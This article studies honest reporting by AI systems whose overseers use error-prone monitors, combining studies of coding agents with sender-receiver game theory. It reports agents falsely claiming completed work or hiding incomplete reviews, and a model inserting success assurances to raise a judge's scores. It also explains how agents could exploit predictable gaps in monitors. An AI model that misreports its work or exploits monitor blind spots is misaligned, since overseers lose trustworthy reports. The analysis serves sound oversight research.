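# Honest reporting by AI systems when the overseer's signals contain errors

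## What an AI system tells its overseer, and where errors enter

People who hand work to an AI system usually learn how it went from the system itself. A coding agent, which uses a language model to edit files and run commands on its own, finishes by saying what it changed and whether the result works. An AI research assistant states how sure it is of an answer. Each of these messages is a *report*, a statement by the AI system about the world, its work or its own conduct. The *overseer* is the person, institution or program that reads the reports and decides the system's rewards or permissions. Overseers seldom rely on reports alone. They also use *monitors*, which are checks that return a verdict on a report or on behaviour, such as a human judge, a software test, a second AI model, or a probe that reads the system's internal activations.

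All of these monitors pass some false reports and flag some honest ones. Whether honest reporting remains the system's best policy depends on how often the monitor errs, how large the rewards and penalties are, and whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the system can learn.

The reports need checking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The developers worked in public repositories and had chosen to share their logs, so the figure may not apply to company code. Results were worse in a controlled test by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to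 review sets of files, using prompts that did not pressure the agents to cheat, and checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading a single line was enough to count a file as covered. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final message either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete.

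### From observation to reward

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a database that fails at start-up. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, which fail. It can then admit the failure or claim success. Five steps separate the failed tests from any reward that follows, and errors can enter at each step.

An agent starts with what it observes, such as test output, file contents and error messages. Its beliefs rest on these observations, which can be incomplete or misleading. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that checks code for formatting errors but kept only the summary line, which gave the number of files checked and fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

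When the agent then writes its report, it can state what it believes, state something else, or leave the matter out. Of the 774 incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study, agents admitted the gap in about 20%, didn't mention it in 27.5%, and explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8%. A monitor that looks only for false statements would miss the cases where the agent left the gap out.

False reports also mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, lists nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These are small numbers, but random errors would presumably also produce some reports that understated success. The pattern doesn't prove intent, since an agent that judged its own work too optimistically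 would produce it too.

Transmission matters mainly when a report passes through intermediaries, because text sent directly from a program to a reader usually arrives intact. A lead agent may delegate parts of a job to subagents and pass on their condensed summaries. Anthropic acknowledges in documentation for its Opus 5 model, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Written records also carry errors forward. One agent in the developer conversations reported fourteen pending tasks when there were ten, and someone had to correct the count in both the chat and the project's status file.

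An overseer may also run a monitor, which can miss a false report or flag an honest one. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that compares each claim in a report with the log of the agent's actions. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had generated a certain file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file. The model behind FaithDetector, when given only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, found nothing clearly wrong with a report of "infinite scroll" on a page where users had to press a "Load more" button.

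Last, the overseer turns the verdict into a consequence. In training, this is a numerical reward. In use, it is more often a permission, as when the developer merges the code or lets the agent deploy it. A sound verdict can still lead to the wrong consequence. For instance, an overseer may check that the tests passed and then reward the agent as though everything in its message were true, even though tests can pass when the agent's account of its work is wrong. An agent can also describe its work accurately when the job is unfinished.

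### Honest reports and truthful reports

A report is *honest* if it matches what the AI system considers most likely to be true, and *truthful* if its content is true, whatever the system believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) drew this distinction early and added a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all or almost all true. A system that is both honest and undeluded will also be truthful.

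Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put honesty into a formula. Suppose someone asks the system for the value of a variable Y, and the system has observed o. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o),

where the probabilities are the system's own. Truthfulness requires only that Y = y in the world.

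Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with an accuracy of 99%. If a linesman wrongly signals offside and the referee trusts him and rules offside, the ruling is honest but untruthful. A ruling can also be truthful but dishonest, as when the referee thinks the player was onside but rules offside to please the home crowd, and the player was in fact offside.

Honesty is a more reasonable demand than accuracy, because a system can give its best guess even when it doesn't know the answer. It is also much harder to check, because an overseer can often compare a report with the world or a log but can seldom compare it with the system's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempts this comparison by eliciting a model's belief separately from the statement under test and looking for a conflict between them. Most monitors do not attempt it. The two studies of coding agents above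 compared reports with records, so their figures count false or unsupported reports but do not show what the agents believed when they wrote them.

Rewarding an AI system for saying what is true can still lead it to say what it believes. If an infallible video review checks every call after a match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, his best strategy is always to call what he believes happened. Friedl and colleagues point out that real evaluators make mistakes, and that much then depends on what kind they make.

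### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of false reports that it flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest reports that it flags by mistake. An honest report that is wrong doesn't fit neatly into either category, but flagging it affects the system's incentives as a false positive does, because it makes honesty less rewarding.

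*Youden's J* is the difference between the rates:

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect monitor has J = 1. A monitor that flags 60% of false reports and 60% of honest ones has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information about which reports are false. A monitor with J below zero flags honest reports at a higher rate than false ones.

On claims from real work reports, FaithDetector flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and passed 97.76% of the faithful ones. That gives a TPR of about 0.87, an FPR of about 0.02 and a J of about 0.85. The plainer detector had a J of about 0.56. These rates apply to single claims, and the reports in the test contained nearly six claims on average, so a detector that rarely flags a faithful claim can still flag faithful reports quite often. If false alarms were independent, a wholly faithful report with six claims would draw at least one about 13% of the time.

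Research on training with imperfect checkers uses the same index, with a trap in the vocabulary: "positive" there means that the checker rewarded an answer, whereas for a monitor of reports it means a flag. J comes out the same in both conventions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of that research, shows why J matters for training. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. With a reward of 1 or 0, right answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong answers earn ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

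(1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = J.

Some training methods score several attempts at the same task and subtract the group's average, which leaves only this gap, J, to guide the model's training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) sets ρ⁺ to 0.1 and ρ⁻ to 0.2 in one experiment, so J is 0.7.

Detection also depends on the *audit probability*, the chance that the overseer checks a given report at all. If a monitor has a true positive rate of 0.8 but the overseer runs it on one report in four, it will flag only 20% of all false reports.

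### Random and predictable errors

A monitor's TPR is an average, so it can hide which false reports the monitor misses. Suppose two monitors each have a TPR of 0.8. The first has a one-in-five chance of missing any false report, whatever its subject. The second catches every false claim about test results but misses every false claim about documentation, and documentation accounts for one false claim in five. The second monitor's TPR for documentation is therefore zero, and an agent that has learned this pattern can lie about documentation without being caught by it.

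A *random error* is one that the AI system can neither predict nor influence. A *predictable error* follows a pattern that the system can learn. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish "noisy" from "systematic" mistakes. An agent may still have reason to be honest when mistakes are noisy, but if it has modelled how they arise, it may have reason to exploit them. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry about mathematical guarantees for AI training. Standard learning theory treats the small share of remaining failures as random draws, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model can choose where they occur.

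Influence is the more troubling possibility, because the system then causes the error itself. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges can rely on surface signals such as confident closing language. They also cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates software environments. During training, it began inserting assurances of success into its simulated output, and the judge's scores rose although the simulation did not become more accurate.

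Whether an error is random also depends on the system observing it. A fault in a test suite may look like noise to a weak model but like an obvious gap to a stronger one. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda asked, "if you make your model detailed enough, what error isn't systematic?" The question has some force. An overseer can't inspect a monitor once and settle whether its errors are random, because a new system may find patterns that the last one missed.

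### Incentives without scheming

An AI system can learn a "best policy" in training without weighing the odds of getting caught. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, a blog post about reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error), describes the basic method. The model takes actions over many attempts, and a reward function scores the attempts. Gradient descent, a procedure that makes small numerical adjustments, then changes the model's parameters so that the good actions become more likely in the next round and the bad ones less likely.

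Suppose the coding agent fails a thousand tasks during training, claims success on some and admits failure on the rest. If the false claims score higher on average than the admissions, training will make false claims of success more common. The agent doesn't need to know that a reward exists for this to happen. An "incentive" to make false claims means that such claims score better on average, and the "best policy" is the behaviour with the highest average score.

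Training does not always reach the highest-scoring behaviour; readers of the post noted that this depends on whether small changes to the current model lead there. Training may also strengthen something broader than the act that earned the reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as making the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations, which could produce a general habit of upbeat endings rather than a specific disposition to lie about tests. Some models may also arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning about their graders. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward.

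### The coding agent's choice in numbers

In the failed database repair example, the agent has seen the tests fail, so the honest report is an admission of failure, which is also true. We assume that a false claim of success earns the agent G = 1 more unit of reward than an admission, and that a flag lowers a report's reward by D = 5. The monitor checks every report and makes random errors, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, so J = 0.7.

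| Report | Chance of a flag | Reward if not flagged | Reward if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0.1 | 0 | −5 |
| Claims success | 0.8 | 1 | −4 |

An honest admission can be flagged as false, for example when a second model misreads the log and concludes that the repair worked. The overseer sees only the flag and cannot tell a false alarm from a real lie, so it penalizes the admission as if it were a lie.

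## Noise and lie detection in classic sender-receiver games

In the database example, a flag reduces the coding agent's reward by five units. Economists started from a simpler case, in which lying carries no penalty, and then added transmission errors and lie detectors. In their models, a *sender* knows something relevant to a decision, and a *receiver* reads the sender's message and makes the decision. The sender corresponds roughly to the AI system and the receiver to the overseer, although some of the models' assumptions fail once the overseer trains the sender on its verdicts.

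### Crawford and Sobel's game

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work mainly with its best-known version. A state θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(θ − a)²

sender: −(θ + b − a)².

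The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, so b measures the sender's bias. A financial adviser who wants clients to invest somewhat more than is good for them has a positive b. The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it does not lower the sender's payoff, it commits no one to an action, and the receiver cannot check it directly.

Exact reporting isn't stable in this game. If the receiver believed every message, a sender with a bias of 0.1 who saw θ = 0.5 would say 0.6. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1, giving the sender a reason to add more. Some vaguer communication can be stable. In an *equilibrium*, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains θ, and the receiver takes the midpoint of that interval.

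One condition fixes the boundaries. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the actions on either side, so the sender's ideal action has to lie halfway between them:

θᵢ + b = ½(aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁).

Putting in the midpoints for the two actions shows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the first of length θ₁, the lengths add up to

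Nθ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since θ₁ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side of this inequality is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so two is the limit. The intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the sender can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The receiver's average loss is then 0.0308, compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, for a receiver who heard nothing and always chose 0.5. Once b reaches 0.25, two intervals are impossible and the sender can't communicate anything. An uninformative equilibrium also exists at every lower bias, because a sender has no reason to speak carefully to a receiver who ignores all messages.

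### The carrier pigeon

An unreliable channel can lead to better outcomes than a reliable one. Roger Myerson gave an example in a 1991 textbook, which Blume and colleagues believe to be the first discussion of the idea. His game has two states and three actions, and the sender can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Myerson's, but they produce the effect he described. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second, and the two states are equally likely.

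| | Action x | Action y | Action z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |

The receiver wants x in state A and z in state B, and y is a safe choice when the receiver is unsure of the state. The sender dislikes z in both states.

Suppose first that the pigeon always arrives, and that the sender plans to release it only in state A. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state is B and takes z, which gives the sender 0. A sender in state B would do better to release the pigeon anyway and get 1 from action x. So this plan fails, and other plans with a reliable messenger fail for similar reasons. The receiver takes y whatever happens, for an average payoff of 3.

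Now let the pigeon arrive half the time, with the same plan. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and takes x. If it doesn't, either the state is B or the pigeon got lost on the way from a sender in state A. The chance of state A given no pigeon is

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½) = 1/3.

At those odds, y gives the receiver 3, z gives about 2.67 and x about 1.33, so the receiver chooses y. In state B, the sender now gets 2 by keeping the pigeon at home, compared with an average of 1.5 by releasing it (1 if it arrives and 2 if it doesn't). In state A, the sender gets an average of 2 by releasing the pigeon and only 1 by keeping it. The sender therefore follows the plan in both states. The receiver's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.25, and the sender's payoff rises in state A and doesn't fall in state B.

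Because the pigeon is unreliable, silence no longer proves that the state is B, so the receiver doesn't respond to it with the action that the sender was lying to avoid. With these payoffs, the plan works for any arrival rate up to two-thirds. Above that, silence is such strong evidence of state B that the receiver switches to z, and a sender in state B releases the pigeon again.

### Noisy talk

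Blume and colleagues add noise of this kind to Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender chooses a message m between 0 and 1. The receiver sees m with probability 1 − ε and a random draw with probability ε, and cannot tell which. The error is random in the strict sense because the draw depends on neither θ nor m.

Let A(m) be the action that the receiver takes after seeing m, and U the sender's payoff from an action. The sender's expected payoff from choosing m is

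(1 − ε) × U(A(m)) + ε × (the average of U(A(m′)) over random messages m′).

The second term is the same whatever message the sender chooses. The first term contains the factor 1 − ε, which shrinks all the differences between messages by the same proportion without changing their order. The sender therefore picks the message with the highest U(A(m)), as it would with a perfect channel. Even an error rate of 40% doesn't change which message is best if the receiver's responses stay the same.

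They don't stay as they were, because ε does enter the receiver's inference. By Bayes' rule, and with all states equally likely beforehand, the receiver's belief in state θ after seeing m is proportional to

(1 − ε) × (chance that a sender in state θ sends m) + ε × (chance that an error produces m).

The second part carries no information about θ, so it moves the receiver's estimate toward the overall average of 0.5. If senders reported their states, the receiver's best action after a message m would be (1 − ε)m + ε/2. With ε = 0.2, a message of 0.1 would lead to an action of 0.18, and a message of 0.9 to an action of 0.82.

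When the sender is biased upward, this pull gives senders in low states less reason to exaggerate, because they want an action above θ and noise raises the action that follows a low message. Senders in high states have more reason to exaggerate, but Blume and colleagues show that the intervals can still become more numerous or more even in length, and either change gives the receiver more information.

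The effect is clear at a bias of 0.3, where a perfect channel allows no communication and the receiver loses 0.0833. If messages instead go missing about 13.5% of the time, senders with θ below 0.133 stay silent and all others send the message "high". (The model has garbled messages, but Blume and colleagues point out that lost ones can produce an identical result.) A receiver who sees "high" knows that θ is above 0.133 and takes the midpoint, 0.567. A receiver who sees nothing can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or the message was lost. This happens a quarter of the time, and slightly more than half of those cases come from senders with θ below 0.133. The average θ when no message arrives is 0.3, so the receiver takes that action.

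A sender with θ = 0.1 has an ideal action of 0.4. It prefers silence, after which the receiver chooses 0.3 (0.1 away), to claiming "high", after which the receiver chooses 0.567 (0.167 away). With a perfect channel, the receiver would respond to silence with 0.067, so the same sender would claim to be high. In the noisy equilibrium the receiver's average loss is 0.07, about 16% lower than with no communication. The sender gains as well, because the two players' average payoffs in equilibrium always differ by the fixed amount b².

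When a perfect channel already allows some communication, noise helps much less. For b = 0.1, Blume and colleagues set ε to 1/126 and find an equilibrium with three intervals instead of two, whose boundaries are at 0.04 and 0.32. In their breakdown of the change in the receiver's payoff, the finer intervals add 0.0028, the information lost when errors occur subtracts about 0.0004, and the receiver's inability to tell errors from real messages subtracts another 0.0015. The receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, an improvement of under 3%.

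These gains also depend on the players reaching a good equilibrium. The noisy game has many equilibria, and the examples above use one in which the lowest senders use nearly all of the message space, so that any stray message looks like one of theirs. Even with noise, no equilibrium is completely honest, in the sense that every state leads to a different action, if the sender has any positive bias.

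In an extension, the error rate varies with the message, so the sender's choice of message also determines how reliable the channel is. The improvement remains as long as some messages have low enough error rates. Senders in higher states use those messages, and senders in the lowest states use the remaining, unreliable ones.

### What the best mediator can achieve

A noisy channel is a crude kind of *mediator*, an impartial go-between who hears the sender's message and passes a recommendation to the receiver by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Maria Goltsman and colleagues proved in 2007 that no mediator can bring the receiver's average loss in this game below

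b(1 − b)/3.

Blume and colleagues show that the right amount of noise reaches this bound exactly. For b = 0.3, the bound equals 0.3 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.07, so the 13.5% loss rate in the example was the best possible. The table compares the bound with the lowest loss over a perfect channel.

| Bias b | Intervals with a perfect channel | Receiver's loss with a perfect channel | Lowest loss with any mediator |
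|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

Neither noise nor any other mediator helps when b equals 1/(2N²) for a whole number N above 1, as it does at b = 0.125. The bound also assumes that the receiver remains free to act on whatever he learns from the recommendation. Goltsman and colleagues found that a receiver who can bind himself to a rule in advance, by handing the decision to an arbitrator, does strictly better than with any mediator.

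### Noise when the players want the same thing

Noise can lead a sender to misreport even when the sender has no bias. Suppose there are eleven possible states (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), with one message for each, and an error rate ε of 0.2. If a sender in state 0.1 says "0.1", the receiver allows for error and takes an action of 0.18. If the sender says "0", the action is exactly 0.1. An unbiased sender wants the action to match the state, so it says "0". Blume and colleagues show that in this setting the sender can report each state accurately and separately only if ε is at most 1/9.

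The remedy is a richer language, with far more possible messages than states. If senders use only a few of these messages, an error will nearly always produce one that nobody would have sent on purpose. The receiver can then recognise most errors and take the remaining messages at face value.

Hernández and von Stengel (2014), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, use the engineers' setting to study a sender and receiver with shared interests. The sender encodes one of a finite number of states as a string of symbols, the channel corrupts some symbols, and the receiver guesses the state. Both players gain if the guess is right and get nothing otherwise. A code is in equilibrium if the sender, knowing how the receiver will decode, has no reason to send a different string.

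Suppose there are two equally likely states, "passed" and "failed", which the sender encodes as 111 and 000, and that each digit flips with probability 0.1. The receiver picks the state that matches the majority of digits and is right 97.2% of the time. A sender who transmitted 110 for "passed" would cut the receiver's accuracy in that state to 82.8% and gain nothing.

Hernández and von Stengel prove that a code is in equilibrium if swapping one codeword for another can't raise the receiver's expected payoff, because a better chance of correct decoding benefits both players. They also prove that with two symbols and independent errors, every code is in equilibrium, even a bad one, provided that the receiver decodes optimally and breaks ties consistently. For example, if the players use 001 and 000, only the last digit matters and the receiver is right just 90% of the time. The sender still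 can't improve this alone, since the receiver ignores the other two digits. When the players share interests, random noise makes reports less accurate and can keep a poor convention in place, but the sender has no wish to mislead.

### A receiver who sometimes catches lies

In the models so far, messages have had no meaning of their own. Blume and colleagues remark that this makes honesty hard to define, because a message means whatever the senders who use it have in common. A lie detector requires messages with fixed meanings, so *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) gives each message the literal meaning "the state is m". The sender is otherwise biased as in Crawford and Sobel's model. If a message is false, the receiver learns this with probability p. True messages never set off the detector. In the terms used for monitors, the true positive rate is p and the false positive rate is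 zero.

A flag brings no fine in this model, and it doesn't reveal the true state. All the receiver can do is choose a different action. This turns out to be a strong deterrent. For a bias of at most 0.25, complete honesty is an equilibrium if p lies between

½ − ½√(1 − 16b²) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²),

and also if p is exactly 1.

| Bias b | Lowest p that allows full honesty | Highest such p below 1 |
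|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.984 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With b = 0.1, a detector that misses 19 lies out of 20 is good enough to keep the sender honest if the receiver responds to a flagged message of 0.5 or more with action 0, and to a flagged message below 0.5 with action 1. For example, a sender in state 0.5 wants an action of 0.6. Telling the truth leads to action 0.5, a loss of 0.01. Reporting 0.6 leads to action 0.6 and no loss if the detector misses the lie, but to action 0 and a loss of 0.36 if the detector catches it. At a detection probability of p = 0.05, the expected loss from lying is 0.018, which is more than 0.01, so the sender tells the truth.

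More generally, a lie is a gamble between two actions at least 0.5 apart, so any sender who lies loses at least p(1 − p)/4 on average. An honest sender loses b², so setting p(1 − p)/4 equal to b² gives the lower limit on p.

Better detection can do harm because the product p(1 − p) in the same expression shrinks as p approaches 1. A sender who is almost certain to be caught faces little uncertainty about how the receiver will respond. For example, with b = 0.1 and p = 0.99, a sender in state 0.9 has an ideal action of 1. If the sender reports "0.1", the detector flags the lie 99% of the time, and the receiver then takes action 1, as the sender wanted. The sender's expected loss from lying is 0.0081, compared with 0.01 from honesty.

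Responding to every flag with action 0 does not deter all lies when p < 1. A sender in state 0 already gets action 0 by telling the truth, so it loses nothing by claiming a slightly higher state. The receiver therefore has to punish flagged low claims with a high action, but when detection is nearly certain, this gives senders in high states a reason to make false low claims. At p = 1, a lie in state 0 can never succeed, so action 0 is enough to deter lying in every state.

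Allowing vaguer messages also solves this problem. If senders can make claims such as "the state is at least 0.1", the receiver can treat the lower bound as the true state. A sender in state 0.9 who makes that claim is telling the truth, so the detector doesn't flag it and the receiver takes action 0.1. The sender can therefore no longer trigger the flag at will. With such messages, full honesty is possible for every p above the lower limit.

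These results show that full honesty can be an equilibrium, but they do not show that it will occur. The punishments depend on what the receiver believes about a liar, and if nobody lies in equilibrium, the receiver has no experience that could correct that belief. There are also less informative equilibria, including one in which all senders below a cutoff say "0" and all senders above it give a single other number. Nearly every message is then literally false, so a flag provides almost no information about the state, and the receiver has no reason to act on it.

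### A sender who lies more as detection improves

Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach a much less encouraging conclusion. Their model has two states, and the sender wants the same action in both. The sender chooses a reporting rule before learning the state and must stick to it, which economists call *commitment*. As in Balbuzanov's model, the detector never flags a true message.

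Suppose a seller's product is good with probability 1/3, and a buyer will buy if the chance that it is good is at least 1/2. The buyer gets 0.5 for buying a good product or refusing a bad one, and 0 otherwise. With no detector, the seller's best rule is to call all the good products and half of the bad ones good. Good and bad products are then equally common among those called good, so the buyer is just willing to buy.

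If a detector catches a quarter of lies and the seller keeps the same rule, an unflagged "good" means a good product about 57% of the time, which is more than the buyer needs. The seller can therefore lie more often. Calling two-thirds of bad products good brings the figure back to 50%, because the extra lies exactly replace the ones the detector catches. In general, the seller calls a share 0.5/(1 − q) of bad products good, where q is the detection rate, until that share reaches 100% at q = 0.5.

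| Detection rate q | Bad products called good | Good products called bad | Chance that the buyer buys | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 62.5% | 0.500 | 0.417 |

Up to q = 0.5 the detector makes no difference to either player's payoff. A buyer who had paid for it would have wasted the money. For other values, the threshold is

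1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)),

where μ is the prior chance that the product is good and t is the chance that the buyer requires. The more persuading the buyer needs, the better the detector has to be before it is of any use.

Beyond the threshold, the seller has no more bad products to lie about, and the seller's best rule is to call some good products bad. If such a claim is flagged, the buyer learns that the product is good and buys it. Unflagged claims of "bad" now include enough good products that the buyer buys after those too. The buyer refuses only when a claim of "good" is flagged. In this range the buyer does gain from better detection, and at q = 1 effectively knows the state.

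Much of the difference from Balbuzanov's result comes from the sender's preferences. His sender wants a higher action in a higher state, so the receiver can fit the punishment to the lie. Ederer and Min's seller always wants a sale and has no common interest with the receiver that would make lie detection more effective.

Ederer and Min find that without any commitment by the seller, the buyer always gains from better detection. With partial commitment, the earlier result still holds if the seller's rule binds often enough. With the numbers above and q = 0.25, the rule has to bind at least a third of the time.

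They also examine a version with three states, in which the detector can be useless however strong it is. The sender wants the same action in the two better states and always reports each as the other. In the worst state, the sender sometimes reports one of the better two. Every message that leads to the desired action is then a lie, and the detector flags them all at the same rate, so the flags don't help the receiver tell the states apart. As in the equilibrium of Balbuzanov's model where senders use only two numbers, the detector works properly but responds to literal falsehood, which no longer has much to do with what the receiver needs to know.

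Ederer and Min leave out false alarms because including them would make the analysis much harder. Their results therefore don't show how a seller would respond to a detector that also flags honest claims.

### When checking costs something

In the models above, the detector checks every message for free. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) instead lets the receiver decide, after reading each message, whether to pay a cost c to find out if it is true. The inspection is always accurate. The sender wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible, whatever the state. Neither player can commit in advance, so the receiver inspects only when it is worth the cost at that moment, as a self-interested auditor would.

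The threat of inspection cannot keep everyone honest in equilibrium, because some lying has to remain to make inspection worthwhile. If nobody lied, the receiver would have no reason to inspect, and without inspection everybody would lie.

Sadakane and Tam work through an example with states spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c = 25/288, or about 0.087. Senders with states above 0.5 truthfully say "at least 0.5". Senders with states below 0.25 lie and say the same. Those in between truthfully say "between 0.25 and 0.5", and the receiver never inspects that claim.

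A third of the senders who claim "at least 0.5" are liars. An inspection separates the liars, whose average state is 0.125, from the truthful senders, whose average is 0.75. With w as the share of liars, the value of this information to the receiver is

w(1 − w) × (difference between the averages)² = ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.625² = 25/288.

That equals the cost of inspecting, so the receiver is indifferent and can inspect at random. If the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the action, the right inspection rate is 40%. A liar then gets an action of 0.542 if the receiver doesn't inspect and 0.125 if it does, for an average of 0.375. The middle senders also get 0.375, so they have no reason to switch to the higher claim.

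The receiver's average loss, including inspection costs, is 0.078, compared with 0.083 without communication. The improvement comes from the middle senders, who report truthfully for fear that the receiver will take them for someone much worse, and it can't come from what inspections uncover, because each inspection is worth exactly what it costs. Sadakane and Tam show that the same holds in the receiver's best equilibrium when states are evenly spread. That equilibrium also has truthful senders at the top, liars at the bottom, and a vague claim in the middle that the receiver never inspects.

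Inspection can also fail because the receiver trusts the sender too much. An equilibrium with inspections exists only if c is below 1/4 and the average state is below ½ + √(¼ − c), which is about 0.90 at the cost in the example. Above that threshold, a high claim is so likely to be true that checking it isn't worth the cost. The sender knows the receiver won't check, so messages carry no information.

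Sadakane and Tam find that, at the same cost, the receiver does worse with an inspection that reveals the true state than with one that reveals only whether the message was false. For example, a sender in state 0.45 might falsely claim "at least 0.5". Under lie detection, a receiver who catches the lie assumes the sender is a typical liar and takes action 0.125. If the inspection revealed the state, the receiver would take action 0.45, which is more than the 0.375 that the sender could get by telling the truth. The inspection would then not deter the sender from lying, and informative communication would break down.

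## How AI oversight differs from the classic games

AI oversight differs from the classic games in several ways. One is that an overseer who trains an AI system can set the consequences in advance, and a program then applies them to every report. The receiver in Sadakane and Tam's game could not commit to a punishment before reading a message. The table compares oversight with the noisy channel that Blume and colleagues studied.

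| | Noisy channel | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the error affects | The message | Often the verdict that sets the reward |
| Does the error depend on the report? | No | It can |
| Error rate | Both players know it | The overseer has to estimate it |
| Response to a report | The receiver chooses it after each message | The overseer fixes the reward rule in advance |
| Meaning of a message | Depends on how senders use it | Literal meaning in ordinary language |
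| Source of the sender's behaviour | A player's choice, given fixed preferences | Training |
| Number of senders | One | Many copies with the same policy |

The lie-detection models fall in between, since their messages have literal meanings and their errors affect a verdict.

### Errors in the verdict

Random errors in the noisy channel weakened all messages equally, so the best message stayed the same. A monitor's errors reduce the coding agent's expected penalty for falsely claiming success, but not the extra unit of reward that the claim earns. If the monitor errs often enough, the penalty no longer outweighs that reward, and the agent's best report changes from the truth to a false claim of success.

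Random noise in rewards averages out if its mean is zero. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error, and its theorems allow for such noise in each reward. A monitor's errors don't have a mean of zero. A false alarm always subtracts five units from the coding agent's reward, so it lowers the average reward for honest admissions however long training lasts.

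The classic argument also requires errors to be independent of the message. Blume and colleagues were able to relax this requirement somewhat. But when detected lies are penalized, a system that is hiding a failure gains by choosing the wording or subject that the monitor is least accurate on.

Misjudging the error rate causes problems in both settings. In a classic game where senders report their states, a receiver who thinks that 20% of messages are garbled when the true figure is 40% responds to a message of 0.9 with action 0.82 instead of 0.74. An overseer estimates a monitor's error rates from a sample of labelled reports, which may come from an earlier model. Training doesn't depend on this estimate, because the monitor's actual errors determine the rewards. An overseer can therefore believe that a penalty deters false reports while training is making them more common.

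### What commitment changes

The carrier-pigeon game shows how much a promise can be worth. If the pigeon always arrives, the receiver can promise beforehand to take x if it comes and y if it doesn't. A sender in state A then releases it and gets 3 instead of 1, while a sender in state B keeps it and gets 2 instead of 1. The receiver's average payoff is 3.5, compared with 3.25 from an unreliable pigeon and no promise. He will be tempted to break his promise when no pigeon comes, because its absence proves that the state is B, where action z would give him 4. If he keeps his word, noise only does harm, and a pigeon that gets lost half the time would bring his average back down to 3.25.

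Commitment can also make complete honesty the sender's best policy in Crawford and Sobel's game. Without commitment, complete honesty is impossible when the sender is biased and the range of states is continuous. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the receiver promises to take an action equal to the reported state plus 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. A sender in state 0.5 wants action 0.6 and gets it by reporting 0.5. A sender in a state above 0.8 wants an action above 0.9, but no report will produce one, so it cannot gain by lying. The receiver's average loss is about 0.0087, less than a third of the 0.0300 that the best mediator achieves. In return, the receiver gives the sender part of what it wants. After a report of 0.5, for example, he takes 0.6 though he would prefer 0.5. An overseer makes a similar concession by rewarding a coding agent for admitting failure.

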